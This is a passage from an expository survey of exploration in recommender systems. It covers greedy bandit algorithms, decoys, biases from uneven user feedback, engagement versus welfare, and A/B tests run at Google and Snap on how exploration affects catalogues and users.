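Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that this usually isn't enough. Each user in their model makes a fixed number of choices and sees the full history of earlier users. If rewards weren't random and a user cared only about the better of her two choices, the first user would try both items, and everyone after her would know which was better. With random rewards, learning fails with positive probability whatever the starting beliefs (within a standard family), and expected regret again grows in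 proportion to the number of users. This holds whether users care about the total, the best or the worst of their results, provided that each choice takes them a little time or effort.

A greedy recommender may never find the better item because, after enough early failures, no single user could see enough successes to make the item worth trying. Suppose everyone knows that one item succeeds 60% of the time, and initially considers every success rate equally likely for a new one. After two failures, the new item's estimated rate is 25%. A user with three choices could see at most two successes before her last choice, which would raise the estimate only to 50%. She therefore has no reason to try the new item, and neither do later users.

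Longer sessions make such failures rarer. For a user with ten choices, six failures in a row rule out the new item, because even nine successes would raise its estimated rate only to 59%. An item with a true rate of 70% starts with two failures 9% of the time and with six failures less than 0.1% of the time. The paper's lower bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of choices per user, but how fast the recommender's true failure rate falls is an open question.

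### Decoys

In the examples so far, results for one item give no information about another. Slivkins and colleagues study the case where the platform knows something about how items are related. They represent this knowledge as a list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every item. The greedy algorithm picks the function that best fits the data and shows the item with the highest average reward under that function.

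Suppose the true finish rates are still 60% for A and 50% for B, but the platform considers it possible that they are 40% and 50%. If it believes this and shows only B, viewers finish B 50% of the time, as the platform expects, so it never discovers its mistake. The false reward function is a decoy because its best item, B, is actually worse than A but has the average reward that the function predicts.

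If the platform knew that the two rates add up to 110%, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 50% for B would imply 60% for A. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if it has no decoy, that is, if learning the average reward of any inferior item is enough to reveal that it is inferior.

The greedy algorithm provably succeeds if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. Success means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever data the algorithm starts with. When the algorithm succeeds, regret grows only logarithmically, because after an inferior item has been shown enough times, the data rule out every reward function under which that item would be the best.

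If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one trial of each item, it may show the decoy's favourite item forever. The proof combines two events:

- The initial trials of all the other items happen to give results close to the decoy's predictions.
- The average reward of the decoy's favourite item stays close to its true value from then on.

Both events have positive probability. They are independent because they concern different items, so the probability that both happen is the product of their individual probabilities.

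This product can be extremely small. The proven lower bound shrinks exponentially with K/Γ², where K is the number of items and Γ is the smallest gap between the decoy's predictions and other possible values. With two clips and finish rates in steps of ten percentage points, K/Γ² is 200. If the unstated constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be about 10^−87, yet the algorithm in the opening example fails more than a third of the time. The theorem therefore shows whether failure is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

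When the greedy algorithm succeeds, it is largely because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that without decoys, any algorithm succeeds if it stops choosing items it has already identified as inferior. They also find decoys in almost all cases of several standard models, including one in which similar items have similar rewards. Knowing how items are related is therefore rarely enough for the greedy algorithm to find the better item when all users are alike.

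### How differences between users lead to exploration

When users differ, a greedy algorithm may show an unpromising item to the few people who seem likely to enjoy it. The algorithm can then use their reactions to correct its estimate of the item for everyone else.

Suppose all viewers finish a cooking clip 40% of the time. For a woodworking clip, the finish rate is 20% + 60% × x, where x is the share of craft clips in the viewer's history. The woodworking clip is therefore better for viewers with x above one third. The platform uses the right kind of formula with the wrong numbers, estimating the rate as 10% + 40% × x, so it expects the woodworking clip to do better only when x is above three quarters.

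The greedy algorithm shows the clip to these crafts enthusiasts, who finish it 65% to 80% of the time instead of the 40% to 50% the platform expected. Because they also differ from one another, the platform can learn both numbers in the formula without deliberately exploring, and work out that viewers with x above one third would enjoy the clip too.

This wouldn't work if the first estimate were 10% + 20% × x. The highest prediction would then be 30%, so nobody would see the clip and the estimate would never change.

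Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, describe a condition called covariate diversity that rules out this problem. Each option must look best for some users whatever the platform's current estimates, and those users must vary in every characteristic the formula uses. If this condition holds and there are two options with linear formulas like those above, the greedy algorithm's regret grows at the slowest possible rate.

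The condition is demanding. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* that it holds only if even the best policy would give each option to a substantial share of users. It therefore does not hold in the opening example, where clip A is better for everyone.

Kannan and colleagues assume much less variation. They let an adversary choose the characteristics of users and items in each round, then add a small amount of random noise. If a single formula predicts the reward of every item, each user's reaction helps the platform learn about all of them. The greedy algorithm then needs no initial data, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The platform learns more slowly when there is less noise, and halving the noise quadruples the bound on regret.

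If each item has its own formula, the algorithm first needs some data on every item. The amount doesn't depend on how long the platform will run, but it grows as the noise shrinks. Kannan and colleagues show that with too little initial data, regret can grow in proportion to time even in simple cases.

When users are diverse enough, deliberate exploration may add almost nothing. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that the greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over the prior, then grows at nearly the best rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem.

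These results depend on the simple formula as well as on the users. In the woodworking example, the platform could use enthusiasts' reactions to predict those of moderate crafts fans because it knew the relationship was a straight line. If it knew only that similar viewers react similarly, it might learn little from enthusiasts about a viewer with x = 0.4. Slivkins and colleagues find that under this weaker assumption, decoys exist in almost all cases, even with diverse users.

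Because a company may not know whether its users are diverse enough for a purely greedy approach, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First. This algorithm starts out greedy and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. In their simulations, Greedy-First outperforms standard exploring algorithms even when users are not diverse enough.

### Many items that are nearly the best

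A greedy algorithm can also do well when many items are almost as good as the best one. It may stop recommending some of them after poor early feedback, but it only needs to keep recommending one of them to do well.

Suppose again that good clips have a finish rate of 60% and the others 50%. A good clip has a one-in-three chance that its average never falls below 50%. The average of a 50% clip is certain to fall below 50% eventually if the platform keeps showing it. So if at least one good clip's average never falls below 50%, the platform will eventually stop showing the 50% clips. With ten good clips, the probability that all their averages fall below 50% at some point is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%, however many 50% clips there are.

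A large catalogue doesn't help if only one clip is good. As the number of 50% clips grows, it becomes almost certain that the estimated rate for at least one of them never falls far below 50%. The probability of failure therefore rises from a little over one third with a single inferior clip towards two thirds with many.

Jedor and colleagues prove a general bound that depends on the number of near-best items. If N items have average rewards within ε of the best, the regret of the greedy algorithm over T rounds is at most

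T × exp(−Nε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + D,

where K is the number of items and D is the cost of trying each item once. The first term covers the risk that all the near-best items have bad luck. The second is mainly the cost of settling for an item that is slightly worse than the best, and the third is the cost of sorting through the others.

With a fixed set of items, the bound on lost views grows in proportion to T, the number of views. It grows more slowly only if the platform starts with more items when it expects more views. If average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Jedor and colleagues suggest testing a random subset of about T^(3/5) × (log T)^(2/5) items. For a million views, this is about 11,000 items. Ignoring constants, the bound is then about 107,000 lost views, or 11% of all views. This share falls slowly as T grows.

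This is not the best possible rate, but in simulations by Jedor and colleagues, the greedy algorithm still beats UCB when there are many items and relatively few rounds, because it quickly settles on a good item while UCB is still testing the rest. UCB does better in the long run, but it can take an extremely long time to overtake the greedy algorithm. An earlier paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020), reached similar conclusions for platforms that start with accurate beliefs about how quality varies.

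### Large-scale comparisons

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared greedy and exploring algorithms on many ordinary machine-learning datasets, from fields such as medicine and language processing. In each round, an algorithm saw one example, chose a label and learned only how good that label was.

According to Bastani and colleagues, the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of the 524 datasets. An algorithm called RegCB did best overall, but Jedor and colleagues describe the greedy algorithm as a very close second. On some of the other datasets, RegCB and the greedy algorithm explored too little, and an algorithm called Cover-NU did much better.

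These comparisons probably overstate how well the greedy algorithm would do in a recommender system. The examples differed from one another, which helps it learn. An algorithm's choices also had no effect on which examples came next, whereas a feed that serves some people badly may lose them and the data they would have provided.

### What a real feed is like

A large video feed probably has diverse enough users to learn a good deal without deliberately exploring. Its viewers have very different histories, and a model that predicts reactions from features shared by many videos can use reactions to one video to improve its predictions for others. But if the predictions for a new video are low for every user, it may never get the views needed to correct those predictions.

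A real feed may not meet the requirement of a simple formula, because ranking models are often neural networks, which are more flexible than the linear formulas in the proofs. That flexibility makes it harder to know whether enthusiasts' reactions will correct the predictions for everyone else. Jedor and colleagues doubt that many practical problems have the diversity the theory requires, and *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that this diversity is difficult to check.

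The condition that many items be nearly as good as the best is easier to meet, at least for mainstream tastes. Out of billions of videos, a typical viewer would probably enjoy thousands about equally. If the feed wrongly drops one, she loses little because another takes its place. Someone who wants advanced woodworking lessons in Estonian has far fewer substitutes.

A large catalogue also does little to help a platform discover which genres a user likes. There are far fewer genres than videos, and she may like some much more than others. Data from other users help only if those users resemble her in ways the platform can observe. If she has watched only cooking videos but would love woodworking, she may look to the platform like someone who likes only cooking.

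Constant change in a feed can both help and hurt a greedy algorithm. The algorithm is most competitive over short periods, and many videos are popular only briefly. But *RIE-Greedy* cites earlier findings that accidental exploration may fail when conditions change. If the feed stopped offering a genre long ago, a viewer's new interest in it may not show up in her data.

Some systems also explore by accident because their choices are partly random. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) analyses algorithms that are constrained to stay close to a random reference policy. If the constraint is strong, the randomness alone provides enough exploration. As the constraint weakens, the algorithm concentrates on the options it estimates to be best, and deliberate exploration can again reduce regret. A feed that adds some random variety to its recommendations may therefore learn more than its designers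 intended, but could lose that benefit if engineers remove the randomness to raise short-term engagement.

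## What engagement data reveal and conceal

The platforms discussed so far observe a reward each time they show an item, but real viewers often leave no sign of what they thought. Someone may love a documentary and press nothing, then leave an angry comment under a clip she regrets watching. These habits affect what a platform explores and learns, even if its only goal is to serve its users.

### Items that draw more reactions

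*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform whose objective is exactly its users' welfare. Each item has a feedback rate, the probability that a user who is shown the item reacts to it. The platform learns how good the item was for the user only if the user reacts. An item's arm pull count is the expected number of times the algorithm shows it. Multiplying this count by the feedback rate gives the item's feedback observation count, the expected number of reactions it collects.

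Suppose a quiet documentary and a provocative debate clip are equally good, and both are slightly worse than the best item in the catalogue. The documentary gets a rating from 10% of its viewers and the debate clip from 50%. The platform's bandit algorithm needs 100 ratings of either clip to conclude that it is inferior. Since the algorithm expects a rating every time it chooses a clip, the platform must decide what to do about silent viewers. Dai and colleagues analyse three methods:

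- **Waiting:** the platform keeps showing the chosen clip until someone rates it.
- **Equal blocks:** the platform shows the chosen clip to a fixed number of viewers, say 50, which almost guarantees at least one rating. It passes one of the ratings to the algorithm and discards the rest.
- **Adjusted blocks:** the platform makes the block longer for clips with higher feedback rates. If the length is 50 × (1 + feedback rate), it is 55 viewers for the documentary and 75 for the debate clip.

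The table shows roughly what happens before the algorithm drops each clip.

| Method | Documentary views | Debate views | Documentary ratings | Debate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal blocks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Adjusted blocks | 5,500 | 7,500 | 550 | 3,750 |

The more provocative clip gets fewer views under waiting, equally many under equal blocks and more under adjusted blocks. Dai and colleagues prove that regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds under all three methods, so a company that checks only regret could miss a systematic tilt towards provocative content. Adjusted blocks are the least realistic method, because the platform must know the feedback rates in advance.

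This tilt matters if feedback rates are correlated with something else that affects users. Dai and colleagues give the example of people who react more to creators similar to themselves. An algorithm that shows high-reaction items more often would then narrow what these people see. Creators may also make more incendiary content if it gets more reactions.

In simulations with 100 items and 1,000 rounds, Dai and colleagues found that three algorithms showed items somewhat less often when users were more likely to react to them. The average correlation between an item's feedback rate and its views was between −0.23 and −0.33. Items with higher feedback rates still collected more reactions in total, with average correlations of 0.43 to 0.74 between feedback rate and reaction count. Provocative content can therefore dominate a company's reaction counts even when its algorithm shows it less.

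Low feedback rates also weaken the incentive to explore. In the earlier podcast example, a one-day trial was certain to reveal whether the show was good, and the app would run it unless its discount rate was above 300% a day. Suppose instead each day of the trial has only a 10% chance of revealing this. The trial would then take ten days on average, and the app would not run it at a discount rate above 30% a day. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 3% a day. A platform with a high enough discount rate may therefore test a provocative show but not an equally promising one that draws less feedback.

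All this assumes that the platform treats silence as missing data. A platform that counts silence as a bad response has a worse problem. Suppose the documentary satisfies 80% of its viewers and a tenth of those satisfied viewers press "like", while the debate clip satisfies 40% and half of them press "like". The like rates are then 8% and 20%, so more data only makes the platform more confident that the debate clip is better.

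### Items with variable rewards

Two items can have the same average engagement even if one divides its audience and the other doesn't. Suppose every viewer watches clip A for 30 seconds, while half of clip B's viewers watch for 60 seconds and the other half leave at once. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that an epsilon-greedy algorithm eventually chooses A with a probability that approaches 100%, despite the equal averages. Their theorem assumes that the exploration probability ε falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring.

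This happens because, as in the hot stove effect, the algorithm collects less data on an option after bad results. Each showing of B moves its total watch time 30 seconds up or down relative to A's average. While B is ahead, the algorithm shows it to almost everyone, so its lead changes quickly and soon disappears. Once B falls behind, the algorithm rarely shows it, so catching up takes a long time. B has only about a 19% chance of being the favourite at any given late point if ε is fixed at 10%, and about 7% if ε is fixed at 1%.

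The bias arises only when options with the same average reward can differ in how much their rewards vary, as they can with watch time. If the platform records only whether each viewer finishes, two clips with the same finish rate are equally variable, so the bias does not arise between them. The bias is also weaker when every option's reward varies.

If the averages really are equal, viewers lose nothing on average when the platform chooses A, though B's creator loses an audience. Haupt and Narayanan point out that content with noisier feedback is often less mainstream, so the bias could make a platform's offerings more uniform. Viewers do lose when B, the item with more variable feedback, is better. Epsilon-greedy eventually finds the better item, but in one of the simulations the bias against it lasted a long time.

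One of two corrections Haupt and Narayanan propose gives more weight to rewards from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make, by dividing each reward by the square root of the choice's probability. A reward from a choice with a 5% probability then counts about 4.5 times as much as it otherwise would. With enough exploration, this removes the bias between two options when both average zero and one has a steady reward, but it can fail with three options. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to get an unbiased estimate, overcorrects and makes the algorithm prefer options with variable rewards.

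The other correction adds a bonus to options with little data, as UCB rules do. It works for any number of options if the bonus is large enough.

### Users who follow recommendations blindly

Some recommender systems never observe how satisfied users are, but do see whether users follow their advice. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends one of two roads. The drivers are locals who know the roads, while the app knows the current traffic. If a driver refuses a road that looks fast, the road probably has a drawback that the app has missed, such as a risk of falling rocks. The app can learn about such drawbacks from drivers who deviate from its recommendations.

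In the model, the back road's advantage over the main road is

x × θ + z,

where x describes the trip and is known to both the app and the driver. Only drivers know θ, which represents the permanent features of the roads, and only the app knows z, the effect of traffic.

Suppose x is 1 and θ is 0.3. The app can only narrow θ to between 0.2 and 0.8, so it uses the midpoint, 0.5. If z is −0.4, the app estimates the back road's advantage at 0.1 and recommends it. The true advantage is −0.1, so the main road is better.

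The driver cannot notice the mistake. She understands the app's rule, so she infers from the recommendation that z is above −0.5. In the model, z follows a standard normal distribution, so its average above that point is about 0.5. She therefore expects the back road to have an advantage of 0.8 and takes it. She would have done the same for any θ between 0.2 and 0.8, so the app learns nothing from her choice.

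Learning stalls because drivers have less and less reason to deviate as the app improves. Its traffic information helps them more than its remaining errors about the roads hurt them, so even experts do best to follow it. Komiyama and Noda prove that once the range in which θ might lie has a small width w, the probability that a driver's choice narrows it is at most exp(−C/w), where C is a constant. The remaining errors make each driver slightly worse off on average, and the total loss grows almost in proportion to the number of drivers.

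The remedy is to withhold the recommendation when the roads look about equally good. In the version that Komiyama and Noda simulate, the app says it is "on the fence" if it estimates that neither road is better by at least w/4. In the example, w is 0.6, so the cutoff is 0.15 and the app sends this message. The driver infers that z is between −0.65 and −0.35, about −0.5 on average. She expects the back road to be worse by 0.2 and correctly takes the main road. Her choice reveals that θ is below about 0.5, which halves the app's range.

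Komiyama and Noda prove that if it can send an "on the fence" message, the app keeps the total loss below a fixed amount however many drivers use it. In simulations with 10,000 drivers, averaged over 5,000 runs, the total welfare loss was 11.82 when the app always recommended a road and 0.127 when it could send the message. A third policy, which first chose recommendations to extract as much information as possible and then switched to ordinary ones, had a loss of 3.23, mostly because early drivers got worse advice. The on-the-fence message avoids this problem because the app seeks information only when the choice between the roads matters little.

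The 99% reduction applies to a small loss, since even the app that always recommends a road loses only about 0.001 per driver, in units where the standard deviation of the traffic effect is 1. The result also depends on expert users who all share the same θ and understand how the app makes its recommendations. The model fits a video feed that plays the next clip automatically less well than it fits a shop that could show two similar products side by side instead of labelling one "best match".

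Komiyama and Noda also warn companies against judging a recommender by how often users follow its recommendations. That rate can be high even when the recommendations leave out much of what users know.

### Users who only accept or reject

The drivers already know the roads, but people often need to try content before they know whether they like it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who learns about several categories of content from the recommendations she accepts. She rejects a category only when her experience makes her confident that another is better. The system sees which recommendations she accepts but not how much she enjoys them.

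In this model, a user's rejection is more informative than an acceptance. She may accept a cooking video because she likes cooking or because she hasn't seen enough cooking videos to decide. But an early rejection can be a mistake, since the first few videos she saw may have been unusually bad. The system therefore begins by letting her gain experience. It recommends one category until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, and later returns to the rejected ones. It starts to permanently drop the categories she rejects only after she has accepted enough recommendations.

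Here δ is the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong category, not a discount factor. Yao and colleagues show that the system needs on the order of 1/δ interactions, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If the system could observe the user's rewards, it would need only on the order of log(1/δ). Reducing the probability of error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions, compared with about one and a half times as many if the system could observe rewards.

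With ten categories and a user who explores as much as a standard UCB rule, the method collects 400 acceptances before it drops any category if δ is 5%, and 2,000 if δ is 1%. A user who explores more shortens this first stage because she accepts recommendations more readily, but lengthens the second because she takes longer to reject inferior categories.

### Exploring for the wrong target

In the cases discussed so far, the platform has the same goal as its users, and incomplete feedback keeps it from reaching that goal. But a platform that maximizes clicks or watch time can explore thoroughly and still serve its users badly.

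Suppose that out of 100 people who see an honest thumbnail, 10 click on it and 8 are glad they did. Out of 100 who see a sensational one, 20 click and 5 are glad. A myopic platform might never test the sensational thumbnail. A patient platform would test it, find that it doubles the number of clicks and use it from then on, so the extra exploration would leave users worse off. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Anwar and Hardt have formalized this gap between temptation and welfare and shown how recommenders can exploit it.

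If a platform explores too little, its estimates of its target, such as clicks, will be wrong, but more testing can correct them. If the target itself is wrong, the platform has to measure something else. An imperfect target doesn't necessarily make exploration harmful, though. If clicks and satisfaction usually rise together, a search for more clickable items will also find more satisfying ones. Finding out how often they diverge requires data on both.

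In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological selection. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

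These results suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political content, but not that it is useless in general. Stated preference is also an imperfect measure of welfare. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan, largely because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

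Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found that young American adults who wanted high-quality news often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study can help explain this gap between what people want and what they engage with, but it can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers selected 20 participants who had it.

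Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, so measuring viewers' interests better did not require sacrificing engagement.

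The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a similar result for a different goal. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative ranking algorithms for six months during the 2024 US presidential election. Polarization fell without a drop in engagement.

Companies may still choose a survey question that serves their own interests. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or two other survey questions did. But people may return out of habit, so a platform that maximizes return visits can still fail to maximize user welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025),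 a study of Netflix, measures how much recommendations increase engagement but does not draw precise conclusions about welfare, because the implications depend on why engagement increases.

Surveys also produce answers for only a very small share of viewings. A platform that explores to find satisfying videos rather than clickable ones therefore learns less from each view and must wait longer for exploration to improve its recommendations. Meta reduces this problem by using its main ranking model's predictions of likes, shares and other reactions to predict survey answers for videos that nobody has rated.

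## Why short tests count exploration as a loss, and what longer experiments found

A platform can measure the right thing and still explore too little because of how it judges changes to its algorithm. Companies usually run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to a treated group, which gets the new algorithm, or a control group, which keeps the old one. After a week or more, they compare the two groups' clicks, watch time or satisfaction and choose the algorithm that did better.

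This procedure can make a company more short-sighted than its managers intend, because a seven-day test leaves out everything that happens after the seventh day. According to Su and colleagues, ordinary tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or a negative one, because recommending items the system is uncertain about lowers engagement immediately, while the benefits take a long time to appear.

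### Why a longer test may not help

In the earlier example, showing the woodworking clip to 100 viewers lost about 9 finished views and gained an average of 545 over the next 10,000 viewers. Suppose a company runs an A/B test in which half of its users get an algorithm that explores in this way and the other half get a greedy one. All 100 trial views happen in the exploring group. But both algorithms learn from the same records, so if the clip turns out to be good, the greedy algorithm starts showing it too. Each group gets about half of the gain, and the exploring group still ends about 9 views behind. The company would measure this loss however long it ran the test, although using the exploring algorithm for everyone would bring a net gain of 536 views.

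Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that shared data can reverse the result of a test. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an epsilon-greedy or UCB algorithm, its regret stays below a fixed amount, because the other algorithm does the exploring. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of users. In a long enough test, the greedy algorithm therefore comes out ahead on average, even though it would do far worse if the company used it for everyone.

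A little exploration is enough to cause this reversal. If the best item is 10 percentage points better than the next, the proof requires the exploring algorithm to show it about 5,500 times in a million rounds.

The bias favors only algorithms that explore too little. If an algorithm does badly because it explores too much, it still ranks lower when data is shared, and the test correctly rejects it. A company that relies on these tests will therefore tend to drop algorithms that explore too much but keep those that explore too little.

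Data sharing also visibly affects real platforms. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Brennan and colleagues gave treated users more of the recently published content. Users in the control group began to consume more of it too, although nobody had changed their algorithm. The researchers had assigned whole countries to one group or the other to limit the influence of friends, so the likely cause was the shared training data.

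A company could keep the two groups' data separate, but each algorithm would then have less to learn from, and engineers would have to maintain two sets of models. It could also give everyone one algorithm and then the other, but demand changes with the seasons and the economy. Li and colleagues propose an easier check that uses the gradual rollouts most companies already do. If overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, the test result was probably wrong.

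### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

To keep the groups from affecting each other, Su and colleagues split the catalogue as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of videos, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%. A video that becomes popular in the treated group then can't appear in the control group's feeds. All of a creator's videos go to the same group.

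The test has to include the same share of videos as of users. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each new video would get about 5% of the trial views it would get after a full launch, and the test would barely change which videos succeed.

The control group kept Google's existing short-video system, which had no explicit exploration strategy. The treated group's feed reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. A separate component proposed candidates similar to what each user had watched, and the usual ranking model ordered them.

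The engineers then counted how many videos became successful. Once a video reached a set number of positive interactions, it lost access to the reserved slots and had to compete in the ordinary feed. Only its later interactions counted toward success, so the reserved slots could not raise the number of successful videos directly.

| Positive interactions required | Period | Change in number of videos |
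|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The reserved slots apparently uncovered future hits as well as modest successes. Among videos that later received at least 10,000 interactions, interactions were distributed very similarly in the two groups, which suggests that the additional videos were about as good as the others.

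However, the number of successful videos does not measure user welfare. Viewers have limited time, and the new hits may have replaced videos they would have enjoyed just as much.

### What a larger catalogue is worth

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from having more videos to discover. For four weeks, the platform hid a random share of the catalogue from each treated user. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared for everyone. The system also retrieved extra candidates to make up for the missing ones. With 10% of videos hidden, a component that normally proposed 90 candidates would propose 100, of which about 10 would be removed.

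Su and colleagues measured the number of satisfied daily users, meaning people who had satisfying interactions that day according to a model that predicts survey answers. This number fell at every level of removal. The drop grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos. They conclude that exploration makes users more satisfied in the long run by enlarging the discoverable catalogue.

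That conclusion combines two experiments, and neither compares the loss from the reserved slots with the later gain. Removing videos at random also takes away established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos the system had overlooked. The researchers warn that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off. They worked for the company whose platform they measured, and outsiders can't check the data.

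Engineers at Snap later found a similar effect on another platform. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer reduced view time by 1.2% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 1.9%). Hiding 5% had no detectable effect.

The loss is much smaller than the share of the catalogue removed because a feed shows each viewer her best matches. If the platform hides 10% of videos at random, her best match is still there nine times out of ten, and otherwise the next best may be almost as good. In one version of Snap's model, keeping a share p of the catalogue reduces the quality of the best match by

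1 − p^(1/α),

where α is larger when the best matches are closer together in quality. A separate experiment gave an α of 14.9 for view time, which implies a loss of 0.7% when p is 0.9. This is within the measured range. By the same formula, a catalogue half as large again would raise view time by a little under 3%, if the added videos were as good as the existing ones. A 50% increase in successful videos is therefore compatible with a much smaller gain for viewers.

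Snap also measured the effect of splitting the catalogue by itself. Shen and colleagues gave every group the same algorithm but varied the share of creators whose posts each group could see. Groups with 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time viewing new and little-seen posts than groups with 70%, and completed 19.0% fewer of them. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, view time for these posts fell by 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because viewers turned to established content.

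Most of this loss should cancel out when a company compares two groups with equally reduced catalogues, as Su and colleagues did. But both groups still have fewer good matches than they would on the real platform. The treatment may also work differently in a small catalogue, especially if it changes how the platform handles new posts, which this kind of test makes scarcest. The headline percentages from the reserved slots may therefore differ from the results of a full launch.

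### Better data for the ranking model

Exploration can also help users by improving the ranking model's predictions. An ordinary test misses this benefit because both groups' models learn from the same data, and because the treated group is usually too small to change that data much.

Su and colleagues therefore trained separate models on data from an exploring group and a non-exploring group. They then used both models in the same system, without further exploration. The model trained on the exploring group's data was less uncertain, and its users were more satisfied, by a margin that grew over three months.

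This is more direct evidence of a benefit to users than the removal experiment, because the two models were meant to differ only in their training data. But it leaves out the downside for the people whose reactions supplied that data.

### The neural linear bandit

With reserved slots, a company decides in advance how much of the feed to use for exploration. Su and colleagues also tested an algorithm that explores more when the ranking model is less certain. The neural linear bandit applies Thompson sampling to the last step of a neural network, in this case one that predicts whether a user will finish a video. It works as follows:

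1. For each user and candidate video, the network condenses their features into a list of 128 numbers, φ.
2. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a score, m. The existing system would convert m into a probability and rank the video by it.
3. During training, the new system also adds up the products φφᵀ from past examples in a matrix, Σ, which records how much data it has on different combinations of features.
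4. For each candidate, it calculates the variance v = σ² × φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which is large if the model has seen few similar examples.
5. It draws a random score from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, converts this score into a probability and ranks the candidates by the result.

Suppose, for simplicity, that φ only identifies the type of video, so the variance is σ² divided by the number of past examples of that type. Suppose also that the model predicts a finish rate of 40% for cooking, based on 1,000 examples, and 25% for woodworking, based on 10. With σ² at 10, the value Su and colleagues used, about 95% of the random draws correspond to finish rates between 35% and 45% for cooking and between 4% and 71% for woodworking. The woodworking clip ranks first about a quarter of the time. If its predicted rate were still 25% after 1,000 examples, it would almost never rank first.

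In the real system, φ describes many features at once, so data on one video also reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. Inverting the matrix Σ takes a lot of computation, so the engineers do it once per training run instead of after every example. They chose σ² so that the uncertainty roughly matched the disagreement among five versions of the model. As expected, the uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos, but it was about the same for active and inactive users.

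A six-week test compared the neural linear bandit with the existing ranking, each on 0.3% of traffic. With the bandit, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users interacted positively with 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

This was an ordinary A/B test with a shared catalogue, and 0.3% of traffic is too little to change the catalogue or the training data noticeably, so the gain probably came from better recommendations for the treated users. Su and colleagues suggest that these users discovered new interests, and that people who watch short videos like fresh content. Exploration can therefore improve results even in a short test, especially if an algorithm directs it at videos that a user has a reasonable chance of liking.

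The neural linear bandit had a modest effect on the catalogue. In a test that split both users and videos, it increased the number of videos that passed 100 interactions in seven days by 5.3% and the number that passed 1,000 by 5.7%, compared with 119.4% and 58.5% for the reserved slots.

### How creators respond

The number of successful videos can also rise because creators make more of them. In the test of reserved slots, the gap between the two groups kept widening, and Su and colleagues found that creators in the treated group were making more successful videos. They did not investigate whether these creators posted more often, made better videos or both.

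Shen and colleagues measured how creators react to a smaller audience. Creators submitted 2.4% fewer posts when their new posts got 32.1% less view time, and 3.6% fewer when they got 46.3% less. A short test can miss these responses because they happen only after creators notice the change in their audience.

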